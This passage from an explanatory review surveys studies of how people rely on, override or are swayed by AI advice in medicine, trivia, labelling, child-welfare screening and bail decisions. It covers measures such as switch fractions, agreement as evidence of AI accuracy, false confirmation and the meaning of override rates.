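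Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two initially disagree. That is the switch fraction, if the person has to choose one of the two answers. They then compare people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it. The calculation for Ben, counting only the 100 disputed scans, goes as follows:

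- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it, which gives 60 right answers.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's result, 76.
- An ideal decision-maker who had to switch exactly as often as Ben, on 50 scans, would follow the AI on 50 sharp scans and get 70 right.
- Ben gets 50 right.

Ben's shortfall is 26 scans. The reliance loss, from switching too rarely, is 76 − 70 = 6 scans. The discrimination loss, from switching on the wrong scans, is 70 − 50 = 20 scans. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, here 16 scans, which gives 0.375 and 1.25. Telling Ben to trust the AI more would address only the smaller loss. He mainly needs to learn that the AI is poor at blurred scans.

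Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. In one, people used an AI to answer questions from the LSAT, an American law-school entrance test. The original researchers suspected that explanations hadn't helped because the explanations led people to rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers, so complementarity was almost impossible however well people used the AI.

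### A reply for the simpler measures

Users of the simpler measures can still defend the averages, even though luck affects single decisions. If an experimenter randomly assigns people to two versions of the software, with the same cases and the same AI, luck should affect both groups about equally. If one group then shows higher relative AI reliance, with no drop in relative self-reliance, that is good evidence that its version helps people tell right advice from wrong. Using both measures also separates switching at better times from just switching more readily, which would raise relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance.

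They also require only counts, while Guo and colleagues' benchmark depends on what the ideal decision-maker could have known. Anna got 80 of the disputed scans right, more than the supposed best of 76. She may have been lucky or noticed something besides sharpness. Real scans and written reviews all differ, so researchers can't observe how often the AI is right on cases exactly like a given one and have to approximate.

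Guo and colleagues offer two ways to approximate the benchmark. One groups similar cases together, such as scans of similar sharpness, and tends to set the benchmark too low. The other treats each case as unique and lets the ideal decision-maker know which answer turned out to be right, which sets it too high. On Anna and Ben's scans, the second benchmark would be 100 out of 100, attainable only with perfect relative AI reliance and perfect relative self-reliance. Using this benchmark means judging people by outcomes, which Guo and colleagues object to. They used it for their main results, then confirmed their conclusions with the grouped version.

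Ben's case suggests why the conclusions can hold under either benchmark. Under the higher one, his reliance loss is 10 scans and his discrimination loss is 40, so discrimination loss is still much larger. The simpler measures are adequate for comparing two groups or two versions of a tool. Estimating how much of a shortfall people could have avoided requires a framework like Guo and colleagues', preferably with both benchmarks.

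### Doctors who keep their wrong answers

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini combined six simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's opinion and then made a final decision. The cases included knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces and endoscopy videos. Seeing the AI's opinion raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points in the pooled results (the abstract gives 2). Accuracy rose even in two settings where the AI was less accurate than the average participant, though one of these involved only seven orthopaedic specialists and 12 X-rays.

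When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 28% of the time and otherwise kept their own. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched roughly 35% of the time, a measure called relative AI reliance. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer roughly 80% to 85% of the time, which is called relative self-reliance. The participants could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they used too little of the good advice. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that underuse of AI is a bigger problem in these settings than overuse, which gets most of the attention.

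They also report an "appropriate reliance" score of 28%, and classify anything between 20% and 30% as poor. The score's denominator is all cases, including those on which the doctor and the AI agreed, so 28% doesn't mean that doctors handled 72% of disagreements badly. If both are right, the case counts as appropriate only if the doctor becomes more confident after seeing the AI's answer, which is impossible for a doctor who was already completely confident. The AI contradicted the doctor's first answer in only 27% of cases, so handling every disagreement perfectly would add at most 27 points to the score.

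All but one of the studies for which the paper reports the AI's accuracy set it at exactly 80%. The doctors' choices also affected no patients. A doctor with a real patient might stick more firmly to their own judgment, or might be more willing to accept a warning.

### One dissenting adviser

Tsuchiya and Baba also gave some participants three or five AI advisers. Three advisers led to better final accuracy than one on the income and dating questions, but not significantly on reoffending, and five brought no further gain. (The average on income rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Beating a single AI's 70% is no proof of complementarity here, because a majority vote of the three AIs might have been right more often than that.)

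The table compares panels of five AI advisers that all agreed with panels in which one dissented. It includes only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Unanimous → one dissenter | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the majority's answer | 88% → 74% | 67% → 38% | 65% → 42% |
| Relative AI reliance | 99% → 80% | 68% → 35% | 63% → 43% |
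| Relative self-reliance | 20% → 51% | 58% → 50% | 44% → 62% |
| Right after the initial disagreement | 56% → 75% | 67% → 37% | 62% → 49% |

People found unanimous advice hard to resist. On the income questions, those who were right when all five AIs were wrong kept their answer only 20% of the time. When one AI dissented, people were less willing to switch, and the difference was significant for reoffending and dating. But their accuracy in these disagreements did not reliably improve. It rose on income, though not significantly, and fell sharply on reoffending, where people became much more likely to reject a correct majority but no more likely to reject a wrong one.

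Part of the fall may be due to the cases themselves. The AIs split on their own, rather than the researchers adding a dissenter to an otherwise unanimous panel. They probably split more often on difficult cases, where everyone, including the majority, is less reliable. Some of the percentages also come from very few decisions, since about 30 people did each task and unanimous mistakes were uncommon. Final answers were still more accurate than first answers over all cases with one dissenter, including those where participants already agreed with the majority, but not over cases where the panel split three to two.

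### Do teams beat both of their members?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, is the broadest evidence on whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but slightly worse (by about 0.23 standard deviations) than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was more accurate. Teams also did relatively better at creating content than at making decisions.

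Those experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and the AI is probably ahead on more tasks now.

A Budapest hospital study fits this pattern only weakly. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026) examined 1,143 possible fractures from February 2024, when radiologists could choose to consult an AI. The radiologists' final reports differed from the AI's output in 144 cases, or 12.6%. The AI was right in 94.1% of cases and the radiologists in 93.4%, a difference of eight cases, so the AI was right in 76 of the disagreements and the radiologists in 68. By McNemar's test, this difference could easily be chance. Counted by patient instead of by fracture, both were right 96.5% of the time.

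Despite the near-tie, the AI and the radiologists differed in the errors they made. The AI found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, while the radiologists found 37 that the AI missed. But the AI also raised 31 false alarms, compared with the radiologists' 19. If missed fractures matter more than false alarms, the radiologists dismissed too much of what the AI found.

Nobody recorded when the radiologists consulted the AI, so it is unclear whether they dismissed its output knowingly. Some of the 144 disagreements may be overrides, and others may be cases in which the radiologist never looked at the output. The previous November, before the radiologists had access to the AI, their reports differed from its output in 15.5% of cases. The drop to 12.6% may reflect reliance on the AI, but it could also be due entirely to the AI's lower error rate on the February patients (5.9%, down from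 9.3%).

The February counts also contain no cases in which both the AI and the radiologists were wrong. The AI made 68 errors and the radiologists 76, and the sum is exactly the number of disagreements, 144. Even if the errors were independent, both would have been wrong in four or five cases. One radiologist set the reference answers, and an expert then reviewed the discrepancies to refine them. As in discrepant resolution, the 999 agreed cases got no such review, so both accuracies may be slightly too high.

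A trivia tournament produced a much clearer success. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had nine teams of experienced quiz players compete with AI partners. On questions that teams answered jointly, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw two AIs' suggestions and gave a final answer.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
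| The better AI on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| At least one of the players' and AIs' first answers | 81.2% |
| Final answer | 81.7% |

The final figure is higher than the share of questions that anyone got right at the start, because discussion sometimes produced a correct answer that no one had begun with.

The conditions were unusually favourable. The question writers tried to write questions on which people and AI would have different strengths, and the AIs often knew things the players didn't. The players had no answer, or little confidence in one, in about half of the cases, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. Giving way is easier for people who know they are guessing than for a radiologist who has already reached a diagnosis.

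When players did have an answer, they made some of the same mistakes as the doctors. Gor and colleagues found that players missed chances to adopt a right answer (3.9%) more often than they gave up a right answer for a wrong one (1.7%). The problem was worst when one AI repeated the players' mistake and the other had the right answer. Teams then failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time, because the players took the first AI's agreement as confirmation.

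The AIs' stated confidence was little help in such disputes, because choosing the more confident side worked barely better than chance. Experience helped more. When the two AIs disagreed, teams chose the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% later, after the players had seen which AIs tended to answer correctly.

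## How does disagreement affect trust, and should it?

People who use an AI often learn much later, or never, whether its answers were right. In the meantime, their main evidence of its accuracy is how often it agrees with them. That evidence is useful if they are usually right and their mistakes differ from the AI's, but otherwise it can badly mislead them.

### What agreement is worth as evidence

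If the AI is right on a share a of yes-or-no cases, the person is right on a share h, and their errors are independent, their expected agreement is:

agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) use this formula in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* to explain how people could judge an adviser without learning the right answers. Each additional percentage point of AI accuracy raises agreement by 2h − 1 points, where h is the proportion of cases the person gets right. The increase is 0.8 points for a person who is right on 90% of cases and 0.2 points for one who is right on 60%. For someone who guesses, agreement is 50% however accurate the AI is.

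| AI's accuracy | Agreement with a 90% accurate person | Agreement with a 60% accurate person |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 52% |
| 70% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 82% | 58% |
| 100% | 90% | 60% |

Suppose an AI is right on 80% of cases, and its users want to estimate its accuracy to within 10 percentage points using only how often they agree with it. A user who knows they are 90% accurate needs about 115 cases, while one who knows they are 60% accurate needs about 2,400.

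The same reasoning applies to single cases, with the person's confidence in place of h. Suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be good (90% accurate) or mediocre (70% accurate). If they are 90% sure of an answer and the AI disagrees, the odds that it is good fall by nearly half. If they are only 60% sure, the odds fall by about 9%. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people follow a rule like this, giving more weight to agreement and disagreement when they feel confident.

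Shared mistakes make agreement an unreliable guide to how much to trust an AI. Suppose a radiologist is right on 80 of 100 scans. A perfect AI would agree with her on those 80. An AI that is right on 70 scans but repeats 15 of her 20 mistakes would also agree with her on 80, because both are right on 65 and both are wrong on 15. An AI that is right on 90, with independent errors, would agree with her on 74. If she judged the three by agreement, she would rate the least accurate AI as highly as the perfect one and above the one that is right on 90.

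Radiologists seem to overlook how much an AI's information overlaps with their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. If a radiologist is 80% sure that a scan shows a tumour, and an 80% accurate AI with independent errors agrees, she should become 94% sure. But if the AI is responding to the same signs as she is, she should remain 80% sure.

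### When people never learn who was right

Psychologists first studied these effects with simulated human advisers. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, then heard an adviser's opinion. Even without learning the right answers, participants could tell better advisers from worse ones, as long as the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. Correlated errors distorted trust in the way the formula predicts.

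Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) let people choose their adviser in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*. Over nine experiments with 360 participants, people without feedback tended to choose advisers who agreed with them. When participants had to choose between an accurate adviser and one who agreed with them, those with feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while the choices of those without feedback varied widely.

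In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people treat AI the same way. In their first experiment, 301 online participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their partner again. They answered, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. The first 20 questions were ones on which people in a pilot study had felt confident and mostly agreed. The majority answer was right on 14 of them.

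Lu and Yin randomly assigned each participant to one of three models, which matched the majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these questions. Each model answered 14 questions correctly, but which questions it got right differed between models.

| Model matches the majority on | Right where the majority was right (14 questions) | Right where the majority was wrong (6 questions) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
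| 40% of questions | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 70% of questions | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| 100% of questions | 14 | 0 | 14 |

The model that always agreed with the majority was wrong on the same six questions, so it could not help anyone who shared the majority's views. The model that agreed least got all six right, so someone who always knew whether to follow it or the majority could have answered all 20 questions correctly.

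Participants preferred the model that agreed with them most, even though it could help them least. The three models gave identical predictions on the last 10 questions, which pilot participants had found difficult, but participants who had seen the most agreement relied on the model more than those who had seen the least. The difference was about half a standard deviation in the switch fraction and a third of a standard deviation in the share of final answers that matched the model's. The trend was the same whether the model was right or wrong. Participants also rated the agreeable model as more accurate, competent, reliable and understandable, though none of them had received any feedback.

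In the second experiment, 466 people used models that matched the majority on either 50% or 80% of the first 20 questions and were right on either 50% or 80% of them. Before the last 10 questions, participants learned how accurate their model had been overall, but not which answers were right. They then relied more on the more accurate models, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant overall effect on reliance.

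Among people who learned that their model was 80% accurate, those who had often disagreed with it relied on it slightly more, although that difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that these people had begun to doubt their own ability. That would be reasonable, because once the AI's accuracy is known, the formula can be used to estimate a person's accuracy from how often they agree with the AI. If errors are independent, someone who agrees with an 80% accurate AI on half of all cases is right only half the time.

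The third experiment, with 402 people and no feedback, varied how confident people felt in their own answers when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreement on confident answers reduced later reliance, but only if the agreements had also been on confident answers. When people had mainly agreed with the model on questions they felt unsure about, a confident disagreement made no detectable difference. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel unsure of a subject may ignore a useful warning. This evidence is weaker than that from the first two experiments because the agreement rates turned out to differ between the groups, and Lu and Yin had to exclude about a quarter of the participants to make the groups comparable.

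### A study that found little effect

Agreement does not always increase reliance. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) had 493 people predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. Ten of the first 15 cases were difficult. The researchers switched between two equally accurate models so that the AI matched a participant's own answer on one, five or nine of those 10. Some participants learned after each case whether the defendant had been rearrested.

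Over the next 15 cases, participants who had seen the most agreement did not rely on the AI significantly more than those who had seen the least. Participants showed signs of relying on it more after medium agreement than after low agreement, but only without feedback. Agreement did make people more confident in their own predictions, again only without feedback. Moving from low to medium agreement raised confidence by 0.38 points on a five-point scale.

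The choice of cases may explain why these results differ from Lu and Yin's. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on difficult cases, where participants were right only 45% of the time. At that accuracy, agreement is almost no evidence of whether an AI is good, so people had little reason to rely more on one that agreed with them. They had no good reason to become more confident either, but they did. Participants also saw the AI's estimated probability for each case and knew from the instructions that these estimates were well calibrated, so they depended less on agreement to judge the AI.

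### False confirmation

Extra confidence is most dangerous when the person and the AI make the same mistake. In a false confirmation, a person gives a wrong answer, the AI agrees, and the person keeps it. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, counted such cases in a study of 109 doctors who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The doctors diagnosed each lesion alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI that was right 80.4% of the time and explained its answers.

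| First answers | Cases | Doctor changed the diagnosis | Doctor wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 853 | 7% | 58 |
| Only the doctor wrong | 359 | 55% | 160 |
| Only the AI wrong | 146 | 44% | 64 |
| Both wrong | 150 | 13% | 131 |

Doctors kept a wrong diagnosis 87% of the time when the AI confirmed it, and 45% of the time when the AI contradicted it. False confirmations accounted for nearly a third of all final errors. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes another study, in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none changed a wrong answer that the AI had confirmed, and these cases accounted for two-thirds of all errors.

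The melanoma counts do not show how many of the 131 doctors' errors the AI's agreement caused. Some doctors would have repeated their mistake without the AI. Others may have changed their answers only because people are inconsistent from one reading to the next. That inconsistency could also explain why doctors abandoned 7% of the answers that they and the AI had both got right.

In the study by Wies and colleagues, the doctors and the AI were both wrong in 150 cases, compared with about 100 expected if their errors were independent. Wies and colleagues describe their correctness as independent because the doctors first answered without seeing the AI's advice. That prevents the AI from influencing the first answer, but some lesions can still be hard for both. Even so, the doctors had good reason to be reassured by agreement. They were right on 66% of first answers overall, but on 85% of those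 the AI agreed with. Agreement was therefore useful evidence, though a doctor who never questioned it would miss the 15% of those answers that were wrong.

Rosbach and colleagues looked for a similar effect in numerical estimates. Twenty-eight pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. When the AI's wrong estimate was close to the specialist's wrong first estimate, the AI's figure had more than twice as much weight in the final answer as the specialist's (0.60 against 0.25). When the two were further apart, the weights were about equal (0.43 and 0.47). Time pressure increased reliance on the AI overall but weakened the link between similarity and reliance. The close group included only cases in which the AI's estimate and the specialist's first and final estimates all erred in the same direction, and this selection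 may have exaggerated the contrast.

False confirmation matters for deciding when a patient needs a second human opinion. *AI and XAI second opinion* describes two positions. Kempt and Nagel would accept an AI's second opinion unless it differs significantly from the first doctor's, while Jongsma and Sand would ask a second person whether or not the AI agrees. In the melanoma study, sending only disagreements to another doctor would cover 505 cases and miss all 150 shared mistakes. Reviewing the agreements as well would catch some of those mistakes but triple the work.

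### The direction of an AI's error

People may also let an AI's error stand even when they have all the information they need to spot it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the given mark was too harsh. Others saw one with a single right answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the given mark was too lenient. Each teacher was also told, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI.

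| Average distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Given mark too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Given mark too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label left harsh marks 0.30 points further from the fair mark (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), an increase of 22%. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks, but that estimate is much less precise (95% interval −0.63 to 0.41), so on its own it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

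The direction of an AI's errors can therefore affect how strongly people dispute them. If a school used an AI that was too harsh on some students and too generous to others, teachers' corrections would give a distorted picture of its mistakes. The study measured the size of the remaining error, not the share of teachers who changed the mark, so it doesn't show how much the direction of errors would affect an override rate.

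The reason for the difference is less clear. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers saw a harsh AI as competent and accountable, so they left more of its error uncorrected. But the paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may partly have been justifying their choices. The effect appeared among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

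Each teacher reviewed one exercise, and the list made the fair mark easy to work out. The experiment therefore tested whether teachers would correct a visible error, which is easier than finding a hidden one. Teachers' concern about harsh or lenient marking may also have affected the result. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* found no evidence that the type of error an AI made affected people's willingness to follow it in a simulated medical task. Its participants were not medical experts and may not have cared whether an error was a missed case or a false alarm.

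### Disagreement among several AIs

People who consult several AIs also have to interpret disagreements among them. With more advisers, the majority becomes more reliable, but the user is also more likely to see a split. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how quickly each happens. They assume K independent advisers who answer a yes-or-no question and are each right with probability p. They define a visible split as at least two advisers on each side, so a lone dissenter doesn't count. With q = 1 − p, its probability is:

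P(split) = 1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong.

| Each adviser's accuracy | 5 advisers: majority right / visible split | 20 advisers: majority right / visible split |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% / 44% | 97% / 99% |
| 90% | 99% / 8% | over 99.99% / 61% |

If twenty advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, yet the advisers disagree on most questions. A user who took each disagreement as a sign of failure would lose trust in a reliable panel.

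Sasahara and colleagues show that when advisers are less than 80% accurate, a visible split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority as the panel grows. This happens with 6 advisers at 60% accuracy, 14 at 70% and 32 at 75%, but never at 80% or above. In large panels, each additional adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by about 2√(pq) and the chance of near-unanimity by about p, where p is each adviser's accuracy and q is 1 − p. The threshold is 80% because the two factors are equal when p is 0.8. A split and a correct majority often occur together, so a split becoming more likely does not mean that the panel has stopped working.

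A close vote is still a reason for caution. With fourteen advisers who are each 70% accurate, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6. Only the margin matters in this model, so an 8–6 vote is as strong as a 2–0 vote. An interface that showed only the majority answer would hide the margin.

AIs often make the same mistakes, which makes unanimity less reassuring. If three 70% accurate advisers are independent and all agree, they are right 93% of the time. If they are effectively copies of one another, they always agree and are right 70% of the time. The user sees a 3–0 vote either way. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often real advisers split with how often independent ones would. Unusually few splits are evidence of shared errors, once researchers have allowed for easy questions and differences in accuracy.

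The model predicts what users will see but doesn't predict how they will react. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, a single dissenting AI, which this analysis doesn't count as a split, made people less willing to follow the majority on two of the three tasks. Sasahara and colleagues recommend telling users how much disagreement to expect and testing different ways of showing the vote. They would also keep a minority answer visible if it warns of a serious risk.

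### What helps people calibrate their trust

The best-supported remedy is to tell people how accurate the AI has been. When participants in Lu and Yin's second experiment were told this, agreement no longer had a detectable effect. Feedback also led Jaquiery and Yeung's participants to choose accurate advisers over agreeable ones. But an accuracy figure based on a few cases can be misleading. If an AI is right on 16 of 20 cases, the 95% score interval for its underlying accuracy runs from 58% to 92%. Accuracy can also differ widely between kinds of case without this showing in the overall figure, and Lu and Yin warn that people tend to apply an impression formed on one kind of question to another.

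Showing the AI's confidence on each case can help with that second problem if the confidence is well calibrated. Fogliato and colleagues cite Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) as evidence that it helps people calibrate their trust. However, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) proposes that seeing the AI's stated confidence may also pull people's confidence in their own answers towards it. If their accuracy stays the same, this shift makes their confidence a better or worse guide to when they are right, depending on how well the two matched before. Stated confidence was also little help in settling disputes in the trivia tournament.

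People also need to know how accurate they are themselves, because the same AI deserves different amounts of trust from different users. In the melanoma study, for example, Wies and colleagues give separate counts for the 15 most accurate doctors, who did better than the AI, and the 20 least accurate.

| | Initial disagreements | AI right | Doctor switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 109 doctors | 505 | 71% | 52% |
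| Most accurate 15 | 39 | 33% | 49% |
| Least accurate 20 | 128 | 81% | 45% |

The best doctors switched to the AI's diagnosis in about half of their disagreements with it, although the AI was right in only a third of them. The weakest doctors switched slightly less often, although the AI was right in four-fifths of their disagreements. With AI assistance, the best group's errors rose from 26 to 38 out of 205 diagnoses. Luck exaggerates these contrasts, because Wies and colleagues grouped the doctors by their accuracy in the same study, and a doctor who was lucky on the first reading would probably do worse on the second even without the AI. Still, the similar switching rates suggest that the doctors did not know how their own skill compared with the AI's.

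A personal record of disagreements and their outcomes could supply that knowledge. It would need to include the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer, the type of case and the eventual result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports similar proposals, in which radiologists would record their impression before seeing the AI's, learn about its common failures and study cases on which they disagreed with it. Lu and Yin suggest that people could also practise on old cases with known answers, which would avoid a long wait for results.

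Such training should include some agreed cases as well, so that doctors also see the mistakes they share with the AI.

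## What does a low override rate mean in daily use?

Once an AI system is in daily use, most organisations record only final disagreements, such as diagnoses that a doctor overrides or actions that a user refuses to approve. Suppose a hospital's radiologists see an AI's answer on every yes-or-no scan, and their override rate falls from 12% in January to 4% in December. There are at least four possible causes:

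- The AI has improved, so there is less to correct.
- The scans have become easier.
- The radiologists have stopped checking.
- The radiologists still check, but months of seeing the AI's answers have taught them to make the same mistakes.

The override rate is 4% under all the explanations, so the hospital needs other measurements to tell them apart. Suppose that in January the radiologists, working alone, would be wrong on 5% of scans and the AI on 12%, including 1% that both get wrong. They would disagree on 15% of scans. If the radiologists keep their own answer in 80% of those disagreements, whether or not it is right, the override rate is 12%. The table shows the results that further checks would give in December under each explanation.

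| | January | Better AI | Easier scans | Stopped checking | Judgement shaped by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 12% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Override rate on complex scans | 27% | 9% | 27% | 9% | 9% |
| Disagreement when radiologists can't see the AI's answer | 15% | 5% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| AI's error rate on a fixed test set | 12% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Radiologists' unaided error rate on the same set | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 11% |
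| Planted AI errors that radiologists catch | 73% | 73% | 73% | 24% | 20% |

The fixed test set contains old scans with known answers, in the same mix as January's. The planted errors are old scans that the AI got wrong, which the hospital slips in among the ordinary ones.

If the scans have become easier, the override rate for each type of scan stays the same. In this example, radiologists override the AI on 2% of routine scans and 27% of complex ones throughout the year, but complex scans fall from 40% of the workload to 8%. If the radiologists have stopped checking, they still disagree with the AI on 15% of scans when they can't see its answer. The fourth cause is the hardest to spot, because radiologists who have learned to make the same mistakes as the AI agree with it even when they can't see its answer. Only the test set shows that the AI hasn't improved and the radiologists have become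 less accurate.

The team error rate in January is 6.4%. It falls to 4.4% if the AI has improved, but rises to 10.1% if the radiologists have stopped checking and to 11.2% if they have adopted the AI's mistakes. Even with the improved AI, the team is wrong more often than the AI would be alone (2% of scans), because most of the remaining overrides are now mistakes.

An override rate below the AI's error rate means that some errors go uncorrected, because radiologists can correct an AI error only by overriding it. If the AI is wrong on 12% of scans and radiologists override 4%, at least 8% of final decisions are wrong. But if the AI is wrong on only 4%, the same override rate could mean that radiologists catch every mistake and override nothing else. Those radiologists would still catch planted errors, even if they often disagreed with the AI when working alone.

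### Labels that follow the AI's suggestions

Seeing an AI's answer can greatly reduce disagreement even when the AI and the cases stay the same. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a 2025 study from the Association for Computational Linguistics, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 online workers to label quotes from community conversations. In the main experiment, the workers read 200 quotes about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York and chose from 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people read each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

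When workers saw no suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of the labels that the language model GPT-4 had picked. When other workers saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the display format. The share of GPT-4's labels that the majority did not choose therefore fell from 60% to between 13% and 19%.

The workers who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers but took longer, spending 66 to 79 seconds on each quote compared with 54 seconds for those working alone. They spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

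The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues used the workers' labels as an answer key and calculated GPT-4's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 out of 1 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The workers' findings about the conversations also differed. Unaided workers found 4 quotes that mentioned basing decisions on data, compared with 19 when workers saw suggestions.

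Some of this shift could be an improvement, because unaided workers may have overlooked labels that GPT-4 found. The task was subjective, so there was no reference standard to check the labels against. Either way, the assisted labels were no longer an independent test of GPT-4. The study also doesn't show that the AI changed people's judgement permanently, since nobody tested the same workers again without suggestions. Experts might be less influenced by the suggestions.

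AI suggestions can contaminate human baselines in the same way. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose was 8% when they worked unaided and 38% when the screen had already highlighted those labels. People who see the same suggestions tend to agree with each other more, even if the suggestions are wrong. In a Hindustan Times comment piece, the engineer Spurthi Tallam advises organisations buying AI to ask whether reviewers judged its answers independently or started from a model's suggestions.

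### Hotline staff who noticed wrong scores

Staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives each call a risk score from 1 to 20. It labels the riskiest calls "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate them. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to test whether staff could spot the errors.

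Staff overrode 34% of all mandatory labels they saw, and 43% of those the tool should not have given. They also noticed scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others.

County records from before the tool existed show that staff declined 42% of the calls that would have qualified for a mandatory label, compared with 29% after it was introduced. The 42% figure is a rare real-world estimate of initial disagreement, although the calls came from a different period.

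Staff could check the caller's account and the county's records, and they had learned the job without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people who started later would do as well. Staff still followed 57% of the mistaken mandatory labels. "Mistaken" here means only that the tool showed a different score from the one it should have calculated, and that correct score was itself a prediction.

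Investigation outcomes support the staff's judgement. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. But no social worker investigated the calls that staff declined, so the study can't show how many of those families needed help. Many field studies of overrides have this problem, because researchers see the outcome after only one of the two possible decisions.

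### Judges who override bail recommendations

The same problem is central to research on bail. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether the defendant misses a hearing or is arrested again. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns what would have happened if the defendant had been released.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases in a large US city where an algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98% without an estimate of how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

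To narrow this range, they relied on the court's almost random assignment of judges to cases, which meant the judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, one judge releases 80%, and 14% of those released miss a hearing or are arrested again. That figure is 16% for a judge who releases 90% and 17% for one who releases 95%. Extending this trend suggests that it would be 18% if judges released everyone in the group.

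Angelova and colleagues made this kind of estimate for many risk scores. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which separates poor predictions from a preference for releasing more or fewer people. On average, the judges' overrides increased missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random.

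The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so a court could not have identified the better ones from their override rates. The two groups seemed to differ in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

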